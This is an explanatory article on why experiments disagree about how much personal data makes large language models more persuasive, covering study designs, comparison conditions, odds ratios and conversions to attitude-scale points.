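# Why studies disagree about how much personalization makes AI more persuasive

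## What do studies disagree about when they test personalized AI persuasion?

Personalized AI persuasion is the attempt to change a person's mind with arguments that an artificial intelligence (AI) has tailored to them. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT. Advertisers and political campaigns used microtargeting long before LLMs existed. They tailored messages to individuals or small groups by recorded attributes such as age, party or personality. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) traces much of the press attention to microtargeting back to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to aim advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. Microtargeting by hand is expensive because someone has to profile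 the audience and write a version for each segment. An LLM with a few facts about a reader can write for that reader alone, at almost no cost, and can reply when the reader objects.

Researchers have reached very different results when testing whether personal data make a model more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When GPT-4 had some basic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran conversations between LLMs and about 77,000 British adults and estimated that personal data added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion. On a 100-point attitude scale,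 a person who would have ended the conversation at 60 without personalization would end at 60.43 with it. Hackenburg and Margetts detected no gain from tailoring, and neither did Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*.

Kobi Hackenburg is the lead author of both a study that found no detectable gain from personalization and the one that reports a gain of 0.43 points, so the disagreement is not simply between rival research groups. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers work up to October 2025, describes the results on microtargeting as "mixed". That is fair, but it leaves open whether the experiments contradict one another or measure different things.

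### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an LLM can raise support for a carbon tax. They ask participants to rate their support from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to groups. One group reads a message from the LLM or chats with it, while the control group receives no persuasion on the subject. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, stubbornness and every other trait, so a difference between them at the end comes from the treatment or from chance. Studies need a control group because people's answers can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. People who have just rated a carbon tax may think about it some more, or pick a slightly different number the second time. The persuasive effect is the change in attitude that a message or conversation causes, measured against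 a control group that nobody tried to persuade. If the control group moves from 50 to 51 and the treated group moves from 50 to 58, the LLM's persuasive effect is seven points.

Actual experiments leave out parts of this design. Hackenburg and Tappin's team used nearly all of it, with three questions per issue before and after the conversation and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts asked for opinions only once, after the message, and used the control group to estimate what opinions would have been without it. This works because participants were randomly assigned; measuring opinions beforehand mainly makes the estimate more precise. Salvi's team measured agreement before and after a debate, but every participant debated an opponent, so there was no group that nobody tried to persuade. Their experiment can be used to compare how persuasive different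 kinds of opponent were, but not to measure a persuasive effect in the sense just defined.

### Persuasion and the gain from personal data

The quantity in dispute is the personalization gain, which is the persuasive effect of an AI given data about its target, minus that of the same AI without the data. Write *A* for the average attitude of a group at the end of the experiment. Then:

gain = (*A* with data − *A* control) − (*A* without data − *A* control) = *A* with data − *A* without data

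The control group cancels out when researchers calculate the gain from personalization, so they can estimate that gain by comparing the two AI groups directly. Hackenburg and colleagues did this, leaving the control group out of that part of the analysis. For the same reason, the gain doesn't show whether the AI persuades anyone at all.

An AI can persuade people strongly without gaining anything from data about them. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, generic messages that GPT-4 wrote without data about the reader moved opinion by 6.20 points against the control group, while messages tailored to the reader's real attributes moved it by 4.83. The estimated effect of tailoring is therefore −1.37 points, with a P value of 0.226, which means that if tailoring truly made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that wide in about 23 of every 100 such experiments.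 Argyle and colleagues found that all their AI treatments shifted attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, with no clear advantage for the tailored one. In the large British study, the average condition moved people by 9.4 points, and personalization added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of that. This gain is distinguishable from zero, since its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.22 to 0.64.

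Salvi's team observed that participants tended to become more committed to the side they had been told to argue, except when they faced a GPT-4 that had their personal data. In such a setting, a persuader can do better than its rivals while moving people rather little in absolute terms.

Public discussion often confuses how persuasive AI messages are with how much personalization adds to their effect. The difference matters in practice because a rule that kept personal data away from persuasive chatbots could remove only what personalization adds. If Hackenburg and Margetts are right that the influence of current models may lie mostly in their generic messages, such a rule would leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

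Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against reading the 2024 result of "no detectable gain" as proof that AI cannot improve personalized persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected that other experiments might well find an advantage.

### Why tailoring might not help

The case for tailoring rests on the premise that different arguments may be more or less persuasive to different people (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*). Differences in how people respond to the same message are called effect heterogeneity. But not every kind of heterogeneity makes tailoring useful, as a small invented example shows.

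An AI might have two arguments for the carbon tax, one about jobs and one about nature, and an audience that is half young and half old. If the jobs argument moves the young by 8 points and the old by 4, while the nature argument moves the young by 4 and the old by 2, the young are much easier to persuade, but the jobs argument works better on both groups. Personalizing by age then gains nothing over a good generic message, which would already use the jobs argument for everyone.

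If the nature argument moved the old by 6 points instead of 2, the jobs argument would still be the best single message, averaging 6 points against 5. Sending each group its own best argument would move the young by 8 points and the old by 6, an average of 7. Even though the two halves of the audience respond best to different arguments, tailoring would add only one point to the six that the jobs argument achieves without any personal data.

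The largest possible gain from choosing among a set of messages is the average effect of giving each person the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of giving everyone the single message that works best overall. This gain is zero if the same message works best on everyone, and it grows as people differ more in which message works best on them. An AI that guesses wrongly about what appeals to a 60-year-old churchgoer will fall short of this maximum, and may persuade her less than if it had known nothing about her.

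Researchers disagree about how much people really differ in this way. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research showing that, with rare exceptions, political messages sway people of all kinds in broadly similar ways. They also cite a 2023 evaluation by Ben Tappin and others, the most extensive they knew of, which found that microtargeting had an advantage that depended on the issue. Salvi and colleagues, working within about a year of Hackenburg and Margetts, acknowledge that earlier literature questions whether effects vary from person to person, but write that most scholars agree on the persuasive power of microtargeting.

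### The main studies side by side

Some studies measure outcomes other than opinions on an issue. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) asked people how persuasive they found AI-written messages and how much they would donate to the politicians using them. Their results favour tailoring, as do those of Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), who tested political advertisements matched to personality in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or donate to charities after reading appeals. Some comparisons in the table use a mismatched message, meaning one tailored to attributes the reader does not have.

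| Study | Format | Data given | Comparison condition | Outcome measure | Sample size | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Timed text debate of about ten minutes | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment, political affiliation | Human opponent without data; also GPT-4 without data | Agreement with a proposition, 1 to 5, before and after | 900 | 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement than with a human; P = 0.04 against GPT-4 without data |
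| Hackenburg and Margetts | One message of about 200 words | One to nine of ten demographic and political attributes | Generic message; mismatched message; no message | Support for a political stance, five questions, afterwards only | 8,587 | 4.83 points tailored, 6.20 generic; no detectable gain |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message for the tailored group; six-turn conversations for some others | Answers from the start of the survey | Generic message; two control conditions | Policy attitudes on immigration or school education | 1,862 and 1,819 | All treatments persuade; no clear gain |
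| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation of two to ten turns | Initial attitude and the reasons for it; in some conditions also demographic and political data | The same kind of AI without the data | Agreement with political statements, 0 to 100, before and after | About 77,000 in three experiments | +0.43 points from personalization |
| Matz and colleagues | Written messages and advertisements | Political ideology (Study 3b); extraversion (Study 3c) | Message fitted to the opposite ideology (Study 3b) | Rated persuasiveness and willingness to donate (Study 3b) | 320 in Study 3c | Higher ratings and larger intended donations for matching messages (Study 3b) |
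| Caffier and colleagues | Social media posts of up to 280 characters | Age group, gender, political leaning, religiosity | Generic and mismatched posts; human-written versions of all three | Share of a $0.10 bonus donated; likes; rated persuasiveness | 658 and 642 | A gain in Study 2, a penalty for mismatched posts in Study 1 |

Every model in these experiments dates from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so none of the figures come from the strongest systems now in use.

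Differences in almost any column of the table could account for part of the disagreement. The comparison condition determines whether a result measures the gain from personalization. The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal data with a human who didn't, whereas the 0.43-point figure compares AI with AI. The first figure is a change in odds and the second is in percentage points, so the gap between them is unknown until both are on the same scale. Some studies also ask people whether their opinion has changed, while others ask whether a message seems convincing, and a reader can admire an argument without being persuaded by it.

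A conversation may give an AI more chances than a single message to use personal information about a participant. That information ranges from four broad traits in the donation study to a participant's own written reasons for her view, and an AI that has it won't necessarily use it well. The topics range from school uniforms to sanctions on China, and some leave much less room for persuasion than others. Most participants were paid volunteers from online panels in the United States or Britain, who gave the material more attention than a political advertisement usually gets.

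Chance and reporting could produce some disagreement even between identical experiments. Salvi's team had 150 debates for each type of opponent. Argyle's team designed their studies to detect differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a true gain of 0.43 points. The figure people repeat most also depends on what researchers put in the abstract. Salvi and colleagues' abstract gives the 81.2% advantage over humans but leaves out the comparison with GPT-4 without personal data.

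## What is the personalized AI compared with?

The carbon-tax audience is again half young and half old, but the AI now has two new messages to choose from. Message A raises support by 8 percentage points among the young and 4 among the old. Message B raises it by 3 points among the young and 6 among the old. Given everyone's age, the AI sends A to the young and B to the old, and support rises by 7 points on average. How much of that rise comes from using people's ages depends on what they would have received otherwise.

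| Comparison condition | Average effect in that condition | Apparent gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 6 points | 1 point |
| Message B for everyone | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Mismatched messages (B for the young, A for the old) | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

The tailored messages are the same in every row, but the apparent gain more than triples from the top row to the bottom. A campaigner who knows that message A works better overall would send it if she had no data on people's ages, so she should use the top row to decide whether to pay for that data.

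A formula gives the most that tailoring can add over the best single message, for any audience and any set of messages. Let *e*(*i*, *m*) be the effect of message *m* on person *i*. Then:

largest gain = mean over *i* of [max over *m* of *e*(*i*, *m*)] − max over *m* of [mean over *i* of *e*(*i*, *m*)]

In the example this comes to (8 + 6)/2 − 6 = 1 point. The largest gain is never negative, because a sender who can pick a message for each person can also pick the same one for everybody.

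A real AI has to guess which message suits each person. If it guesses right with probability *q* in both age groups, its messages move people by 7*q* + 3.5(1 − *q*) points on average. It has to be right more than 71% of the time to beat message A, but only 29% of the time to beat message B. An AI that chose by coin toss would therefore look better than a generic message like B without using any information about the person. Compared with fully mismatched messages, any right guesses produce a gain.

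Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can make tailoring look useful even when one message is best for everyone. Suppose a sample is half young and half old. Message A moves the young by 8 points and the old by 4, while message B moves the young by 4 and the old by 2. A researcher who wrongly believes that B suits the old would count A for the young and B for the old as matched, and these would average 5 points. The reverse pairing would average 4, so she would report a gain of one point from tailoring. Sending A to everyone would have averaged 6.

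The choice of comparison can also make a published result several times larger or smaller. Simchon and colleagues simulated how 100,000 people would respond to political advertisements, counting people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale. Advertisements with no mismatch to the reader's personality persuaded 2,490 more people than those with a median mismatch. Using the same ratings, the best-matched advertisements persuaded 11,405 more people than the worst-matched, a difference over four times as large.

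Argyle and colleagues, and separately Hackenburg and Margetts, found no clear gain from personalized messages over a generic one. Matz and colleagues did find a gain, but over messages fitted to the opposite ideology. This is the pattern we would expect from the invented example, but Matz and colleagues also relied on ratings and intended donations, so the choice of comparison may not fully explain the difference.

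Comparing a personalized AI with a human measures the effect of using an AI as well as the effect of using personal data. If a human campaigner's message raised support by 4 points on average, the AI's tailored messages would beat hers by 3 points. Two of those points would come from replacing her with an AI that sends everyone message A, and only one from knowing people's ages. The 81.2% figure from the GPT-4 debates also combines these two effects.

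### The GPT-4 debates

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant filled in a short survey on six personal attributes, from gender to political affiliation. The researchers' platform then matched each participant with an opponent and gave the pair one of 30 propositions to debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. It randomly assigned who would argue for the proposition and who against.

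The 600 debates were split equally between four types of opponent: a human or GPT-4, each with or without access to the participant's survey answers. Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI.

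The researchers reversed the scale for people who had argued in favour, so that a higher number always meant being closer to the opponent's side. For example, a woman who argued for school uniforms and went from 4 to 3 would score 2 before the debate and 3 after it, one step toward her opponent. The researchers then estimated the odds of ending above any given point on this scale, taking the starting rating into account. They assumed that a given type of opponent multiplies those odds by the same factor at every point on the scale.

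When two humans debated and neither had data about the other, both counted toward the results. When one had data about the other, only the person without data counted, since they were in the same position as someone debating GPT-4 when it had data about them. This left 750 participants in the analysis.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, relative to a human without data | 95% confidence interval | P value |
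|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only GPT-4 with data was detectably more persuasive than a human without data. The interval for GPT-4 without data runs from a modest disadvantage to an advantage of nearly 81.2%, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive when neither had data.

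### Separating the data from the AI

Odds ratios combine by multiplication, so the headline 81.2% splits into one factor for the switch from human to AI and another for the data:

1.81 (personalized GPT-4 against a human) ≈ 1.22 (GPT-4 against a human, neither with data) × 1.49 (GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without)

The personalization gain is therefore an odds ratio of about 1.49, or 49% higher odds rather than 81%. On a logarithmic scale, where the two effects add, personal data accounts for about two-thirds of the 81% increase and the switch from human to AI for the other third. When Salvi and colleagues directly compared GPT-4 with and without personal data, they got a P value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The true ratio could be well above or below 1.49.

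One could also compare personalized GPT-4 with the humans who had data. Those humans did slightly worse than humans without data, though the difference was not detectable. Dividing 1.81 by their 0.84 gives a ratio of about 2.15. The same debates with personalized GPT-4 can therefore give 1.49, 1.81 or 2.15, depending on the comparison group. The 2.15 is probably the least informative, because the humans had to read a profile and work out how to use it with no extra time.

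The researchers' abstract also expresses the main result as a percentage. When personalized GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.81 divided by 2.81). The same calculation gives about 60% for GPT-4 with data compared with GPT-4 without it, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 may not completely isolate the effect of the data. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on the same experiment with 820 participants at that point and nearly identical estimates, includes the prompts. Without data, GPT-4 was told to pretend to take part in an online debate and write a short argument for its side. With data, the prompt also listed the participant's attributes and told the model to use them to craft arguments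 "more likely to persuade and convince your opponent". Only the personalized version was explicitly told to persuade its opponent, so some of the 1.49 could come from that instruction rather than the attributes. The instruction may have made little difference, since debating for a side implies a similar goal, but giving it to both versions would remove this difference between them.

The right comparison, between one AI and another, gives a smaller effect than the headline figure but does not remove the disagreement. The odds ratio is still sizeable at 1.49, while the large British study made the same kind of comparison and found a gain of 0.43 points. Whether these results are far apart depends on how many points on an attitude scale an odds ratio of 1.49 corresponds to.

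### How strong were the human opponents?

The quality of the human opponents affects the 81.2% but not the 1.49, which compares one AI persuader with another. These humans were probably not a demanding standard. They were online workers who received $3.15 for completing a debate, whether or not they persuaded anyone. Each could take part only once, so nobody improved with practice, and they had only minutes to argue about a topic they had not chosen. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the time limits may have held people back.

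The researchers manually checked every debate. They discarded 20 in which a participant appeared to have used an LLM or plagiarized text, and another 13 with incomplete or unacceptable answers, such as empty or nonsensical text. They then recruited new participants to replace all 33 debates. Without these checks, some of the human opponents would have relied on LLMs or copied text, and others would hardly have argued at all.

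Assigning sides at random could also have weakened the humans, since someone who supports the death penalty may argue poorly against it, whereas GPT-4 will write for either side on request. Salvi and colleagues added the opponent's prior opinion to their model and found that it made no detectable difference (P = 0.22). They also repeated the analysis using only opponents who had argued for a side they already agreed with. If insincerity had been holding the humans back, GPT-4's advantage should have shrunk, but the estimate was 122.8% higher odds, with an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%. Because that interval includes both much smaller and much larger advantages, the check offers some reassurance that random sides did not create the result but gives little indication of how large the advantage would be among sincere debaters.

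The hardening of participants' opinions also makes the human opponents look less persuasive. In the 2024 version of the results, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points toward their own assigned side, while people who debated GPT-4 with data moved 0.14 points toward the AI's side. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the format partly caused the hardening. Participants wrote their own opening argument before they saw their opponent's, and may have persuaded themselves by writing it.

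If that is right, human opponents may have been persuasive despite the −0.22. Suppose that writing one's own arguments shifts people by −0.40. A human opponent who leaves them at −0.22 has then moved them by 0.18 points, and a personalized GPT-4 that leaves them at +0.14 has moved them by 0.54, three times as much. If self-persuasion accounted for only −0.22, the human opponents had no effect. The difference between the two opponents is 0.36 points either way, but calling GPT-4 "three times as persuasive" makes sense only in the first case. To tell which case is right, the experiment would have needed a group that wrote arguments and never saw a reply.

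How participants react to AI also affects any comparison with humans. About three in four people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, and people who believed they were facing an AI moved further toward their opponent's position. Perhaps people find it easier to concede to a machine, or perhaps they took a well-written argument as a sign that a machine had produced it. When Salvi and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 over humans fell only from 81.2% to 70.2%.

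### Paid and expert persuaders

A figure like 81.2% partly reflects the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Studies that gave neither side personal data show how much this difference can vary. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between LLMs and humans on average. Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

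The results behind that average vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They could not identify any single factor, such as the AI model or the use of a conversation, that explained it. A combination of factors explained most of it, but they warn that with only twelve results, their statistical model may be fitting noise. The debates with GPT-4 were the only study in their collection that used personalization, so the analysis provides little evidence about the value of personal data. It does suggest that nobody should assume a fixed gap between AI and humans and subtract it from other studies' results.

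Human persuaders might do better if they had something to gain. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, point out that unmotivated human opponents can make AI look better than it is. They had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions for money. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a human or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the platform randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

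Quiz takers still chose Claude's answer more often than a human's, 67.5% of the time compared with 59.9%, a difference of 7.6 points with an interval from 4.7 to 10.6. Misleading advice from Claude cut accuracy by 15.1 points compared with people who took the quiz alone, while misleading advice from humans cut it by 7.8. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, so a shorter quiz would have given a larger overall lead.

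In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 against the human results from their first experiment. The AI's lead was only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.073). All the human persuaders were offered a bonus for winning, so the work shows that an AI can beat people with that incentive, but not how much the bonus helped them.

The best evidence on how much it matters which humans the AI is compared with comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a series of experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. AIs and five groups of humans tried to change British people's minds on ten policy issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

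| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 selected online workers | Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
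| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) |

Of the human groups in the table, the random online workers are the most similar to the human opponents in the GPT-4 debates, although the workers in the table could win a £10 bonus for finishing in the top tenth. The AI's lead over these workers was twice its lead over the coached debaters. Choosing different humans changed the result by about four points, nearly ten times the 0.43 points that personal data added in the large British study. The researchers did not vary what the AI knew about people, so personalization does not explain this difference.

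Once the human persuaders were reasonably good, using stronger ones made less difference than one might expect. The debaters included four world champions, had voted on which positions to argue and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement. The table's comparison of debaters before and after coaching is a little misleading because it uses different averages for the AI. Compared with the AI conversations in their own experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive individual human across the first two experiments moved people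 by 9.9 points, 4.0 less than the AI.

The AI's advantage over human persuaders also depends on the outcome and when it is measured. When canvassers from a fundraising firm and an AI each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations, compared with about twice as effective at changing policy attitudes. When the researchers contacted participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's average lead over all the human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5.

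Hackenburg and colleagues held one group of AI conversations to roughly the coached debaters' message length and reply speed, and this eliminated the AI's lead. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI without these limits averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With the limits, its lead was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12, which fits the researchers' view that the AI is more persuasive largely because it supplies more information.

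Some of the rules may also have slowed the human persuaders. The platform blocked copying and pasting, to keep out AI-generated text, and stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer. Persuaders and participants were strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of the experts here.

Message length helps explain the older debate study. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. Under those conditions, GPT-4 without personal data had no detectable lead over ordinary online workers. GPT-4 was weaker than the models in the 2026 experiments, so length may not be the only reason, but the limit removed what seems to be AI's main advantage over people. In the same debates, a current model writing at full length would probably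 beat the human opponents by much more, even if the personal data added nothing.

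## How large are 81% higher odds on an attitude scale?

Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If 20 out of 100 people support a carbon tax, the odds of support are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 50 support it, the odds are 1, and if 90 do, the odds are 9. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so "81% higher odds" means an odds ratio of 1.81. How many supporters this adds depends on how many there were to begin with.

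| Support at first | Odds | Odds × 1.81 | Support afterwards | Increase in supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 8.7% | 74% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 31.2% | 56% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.81 | 64.4% | 29% |
| 90% | 9 | 16.3 | 94.2% | 5% |

Odds that are 81% higher mean nearly 81% more supporters when supporters are rare, but about four more people in every hundred when almost everyone already agrees.

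### From two answers to five

The agreement scale in the GPT-4 debates ran from 1 to 5, so it can be divided at four cut-points: above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. Each cut-point has its own odds of a rating above it. A proportional odds model assumes that the odds ratio between two groups is the same at every cut-point, so one number can describe the difference between them across the whole scale.

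Real answers sometimes come close to this. The University of Virginia Library's *Fitting and Interpreting a Proportional Odds Model* uses a 1991 American survey that placed 407 Republicans and 428 Democrats on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. The odds of being more conservative than "very liberal" were 377 to 30 among Republicans and 348 to 80 among Democrats, a ratio of 2.9. The ratios at the next three cut-points up the scale were 2.6, 2.8 and 2.2. A single ratio would summarize all four fairly well, though it would overstate the difference at the most conservative end.

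Salvi's team used a version of this model. For each cut-point *a* from 1 to 4:

log odds of ending above *a* = *c*(*a*) + *s*(*a*, starting rating) + *t*(opponent)

The term *c* sets the general level at each cut-point, and *s* adjusts it for where the person started. The term *t* is the effect of the opponent, measured relative to a human who has no data. For GPT-4 with data, *t* is about 0.59, and raising *e* to that power gives the odds ratio of 1.81.

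The model is only "partially" proportional because *s* can differ between cut-points while *t* cannot. Williams (2019), writing about *gologit2*, describes such models as less restrictive than the ordinary ordered model, whose assumptions real data often violate. In the 2024 working paper, Salvi and colleagues tested whether the odds ratios were constant across cut-points. The test clearly rejected this for the starting rating but did not reject it for the types of opponent, with P values of 0.32 for GPT-4 with data, 0.12 for GPT-4 without it and 0.06 for humans with data. With about 150 debates of each type, though, the test could easily miss moderate differences between cut-points.

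Salvi and colleagues used an ordinal model because linear regression, though simpler and able to give an answer in points, treats every step on the scale as the same size. Moving from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 2 may take much more persuasion than moving from 3 to 4, or much less, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone. The ordinal model requires only that the five answers mark off ranges of an underlying opinion in the right order. This is a good statistical reason for using odds, but readers cannot directly compare the result with a shift on a 0-to-100 scale.

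### Where "64.4% of the time" comes from

Suppose two people begin with the same rating, and one debates GPT-4 with personal data while the other debates a human. If the first person ends closer to their opponent's side than the second does to theirs, GPT-4 was more persuasive. If both end on the same rating, the pair is a tie. The published figure, 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, is calculated by leaving out ties and treating the odds ratio as the odds that GPT-4 was more persuasive.

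The pairs are hypothetical, since each participant debated only one opponent. The formula is exact when there are two possible answers and approximate when there are five. For two people who both start at the neutral rating of 3, the working paper's coefficients imply that GPT-4 wins about 41% of pairs, the human wins 24%, and 35% are ties. GPT-4 therefore wins fewer than half of all pairs, but about 63% of those with a winner, which is close to the published 64.4%.

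The 64.4% is also not the share of people whom GPT-4 persuaded. If two people start at 3, and the one who debates a human hardens to 2 while the one who debates GPT-4 stays at 3, GPT-4 wins the pair without having moved anyone toward its side. Many of its wins could be like this, because participants in the other three groups tended to harden.

The Decoder's news article *A personalized chatbot is more likely to change your mind* reported the 2024 version of the odds estimate as an increase in agreement of "a remarkable 81.7 percent". This can't be right either, because the average change among people who debated another human was negative (−0.22). A change 81.7% larger would be −0.40, which would make GPT-4 the worse persuader.

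### Converting the odds into points

Salvi and colleagues also ran a linear regression to make the result more intuitive, though they warned that it suits their data less well. They estimated that people who debated GPT-4 with data ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human without data. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so 0.36 is 9% of its range, or 9 percentage points.

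These 9 points include the switch from a human to an AI. The main article describes the other types of opponent only as not significantly different from humans in this regression, so estimating the personalization gain in points takes a conversion. If personal data accounted for the same two-thirds of the 0.36 points as of the increase in log odds, then:

- 0.67 × 0.36 ≈ 0.24 points on the 1-to-5 scale
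- 0.24 / 4 = 6 percentage points

The average gain is the same as if 24 out of every 100 people ended one step closer to GPT-4's side because it had their data, and everyone else ended where they would have anyway.

The 6-point figure is a rough conversion. It assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, an assumption Salvi and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also assumes that points rise in proportion to log odds, and that one step on a five-point scale equals 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The estimate of 0.36 is uncertain too, and so is the share of it that comes from personal data.

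The average changes in the working paper provide a check on the converted figure that doesn't involve odds. On average, people who debated GPT-4 with data moved 0.14 points toward its side, while people who debated GPT-4 without data moved away from its side. The difference was therefore more than 0.14 points, or 3.5 percentage points. If GPT-4 without data did at least as well as the human opponents, as its odds ratio suggests, the difference was no more than 0.36 points, or 9 percentage points. The converted figure falls near the middle of this range.

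### Why the starting opinion matters

The same odds ratio can correspond to quite different shifts in points. Suppose an AI without personal data leaves one audience spread around the middle of a 1-to-5 scale and another bunched near the bottom. Suppose also that giving the AI personal data multiplies the odds by 1.49 at every cut-point for both audiences.

| Share of the audience | Mid-scale, no data | Mid-scale, with data | Near the end, no data | Near the end, with data |
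|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 90% | 93.1% | 20% | 27.1% |
| Above 2 | 70% | 77.7% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Above 3 | 30% | 39.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Above 4 | 10% | 14.2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Average rating | 3.00 | 3.24 | 1.28 | 1.39 |

The average rating is 1 plus the sum of the four shares above it. Personal data raises it by 0.24 points in the mid-scale audience and 0.11 in the other, or 6.0 and 2.7 percentage points. An odds ratio moves the most people across a cut-point when the audience splits about evenly there, and very few when nearly everyone is on the same side. The shift would also be small if almost everyone answered 3, even though 3 is the middle of the scale.

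For participants in the GPT-4 debates, the starting rating matters less than it might seem from this example. This table shows the average final rating for each starting rating and type of opponent, calculated from the coefficients in Salvi and colleagues' working paper. Higher ratings are closer to the opponent's side.

| Starting rating | After debating a human | After GPT-4 without data | After GPT-4 with data | Gain from personal data |
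|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 2.05 | 6.5 pp |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.34 | 2.56 | 5.7 pp |
| 3 | 2.76 | 2.86 | 3.06 | 5.0 pp |
| 4 | 3.39 | 3.48 | 3.68 | 5.0 pp |
| 5 | 3.87 | 3.99 | 4.22 | 5.9 pp |

The gain is between 5.0 and 6.5 points at every starting rating, and it is slightly larger at the ends of the scale than in the middle. People who began at an end often gave a different answer after the debate. Among those who started at 5 and debated a human, only an estimated 42% were still at 5 afterwards. They had fully agreed with their opponent and then had to argue the other side, which may have changed some of their minds. Because their final ratings were so spread out, an 81% increase in the odds could shift many of them.

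Averaging the ratings still assumes that the steps are equal, but these figures don't depend on the assumption that points rise in proportion to log odds. They come from an earlier version of the study, which included all the debates with GPT-4 and all but 40 of the debates between humans. The rough conversion is easier to trust because these figures are so close to 6 points.

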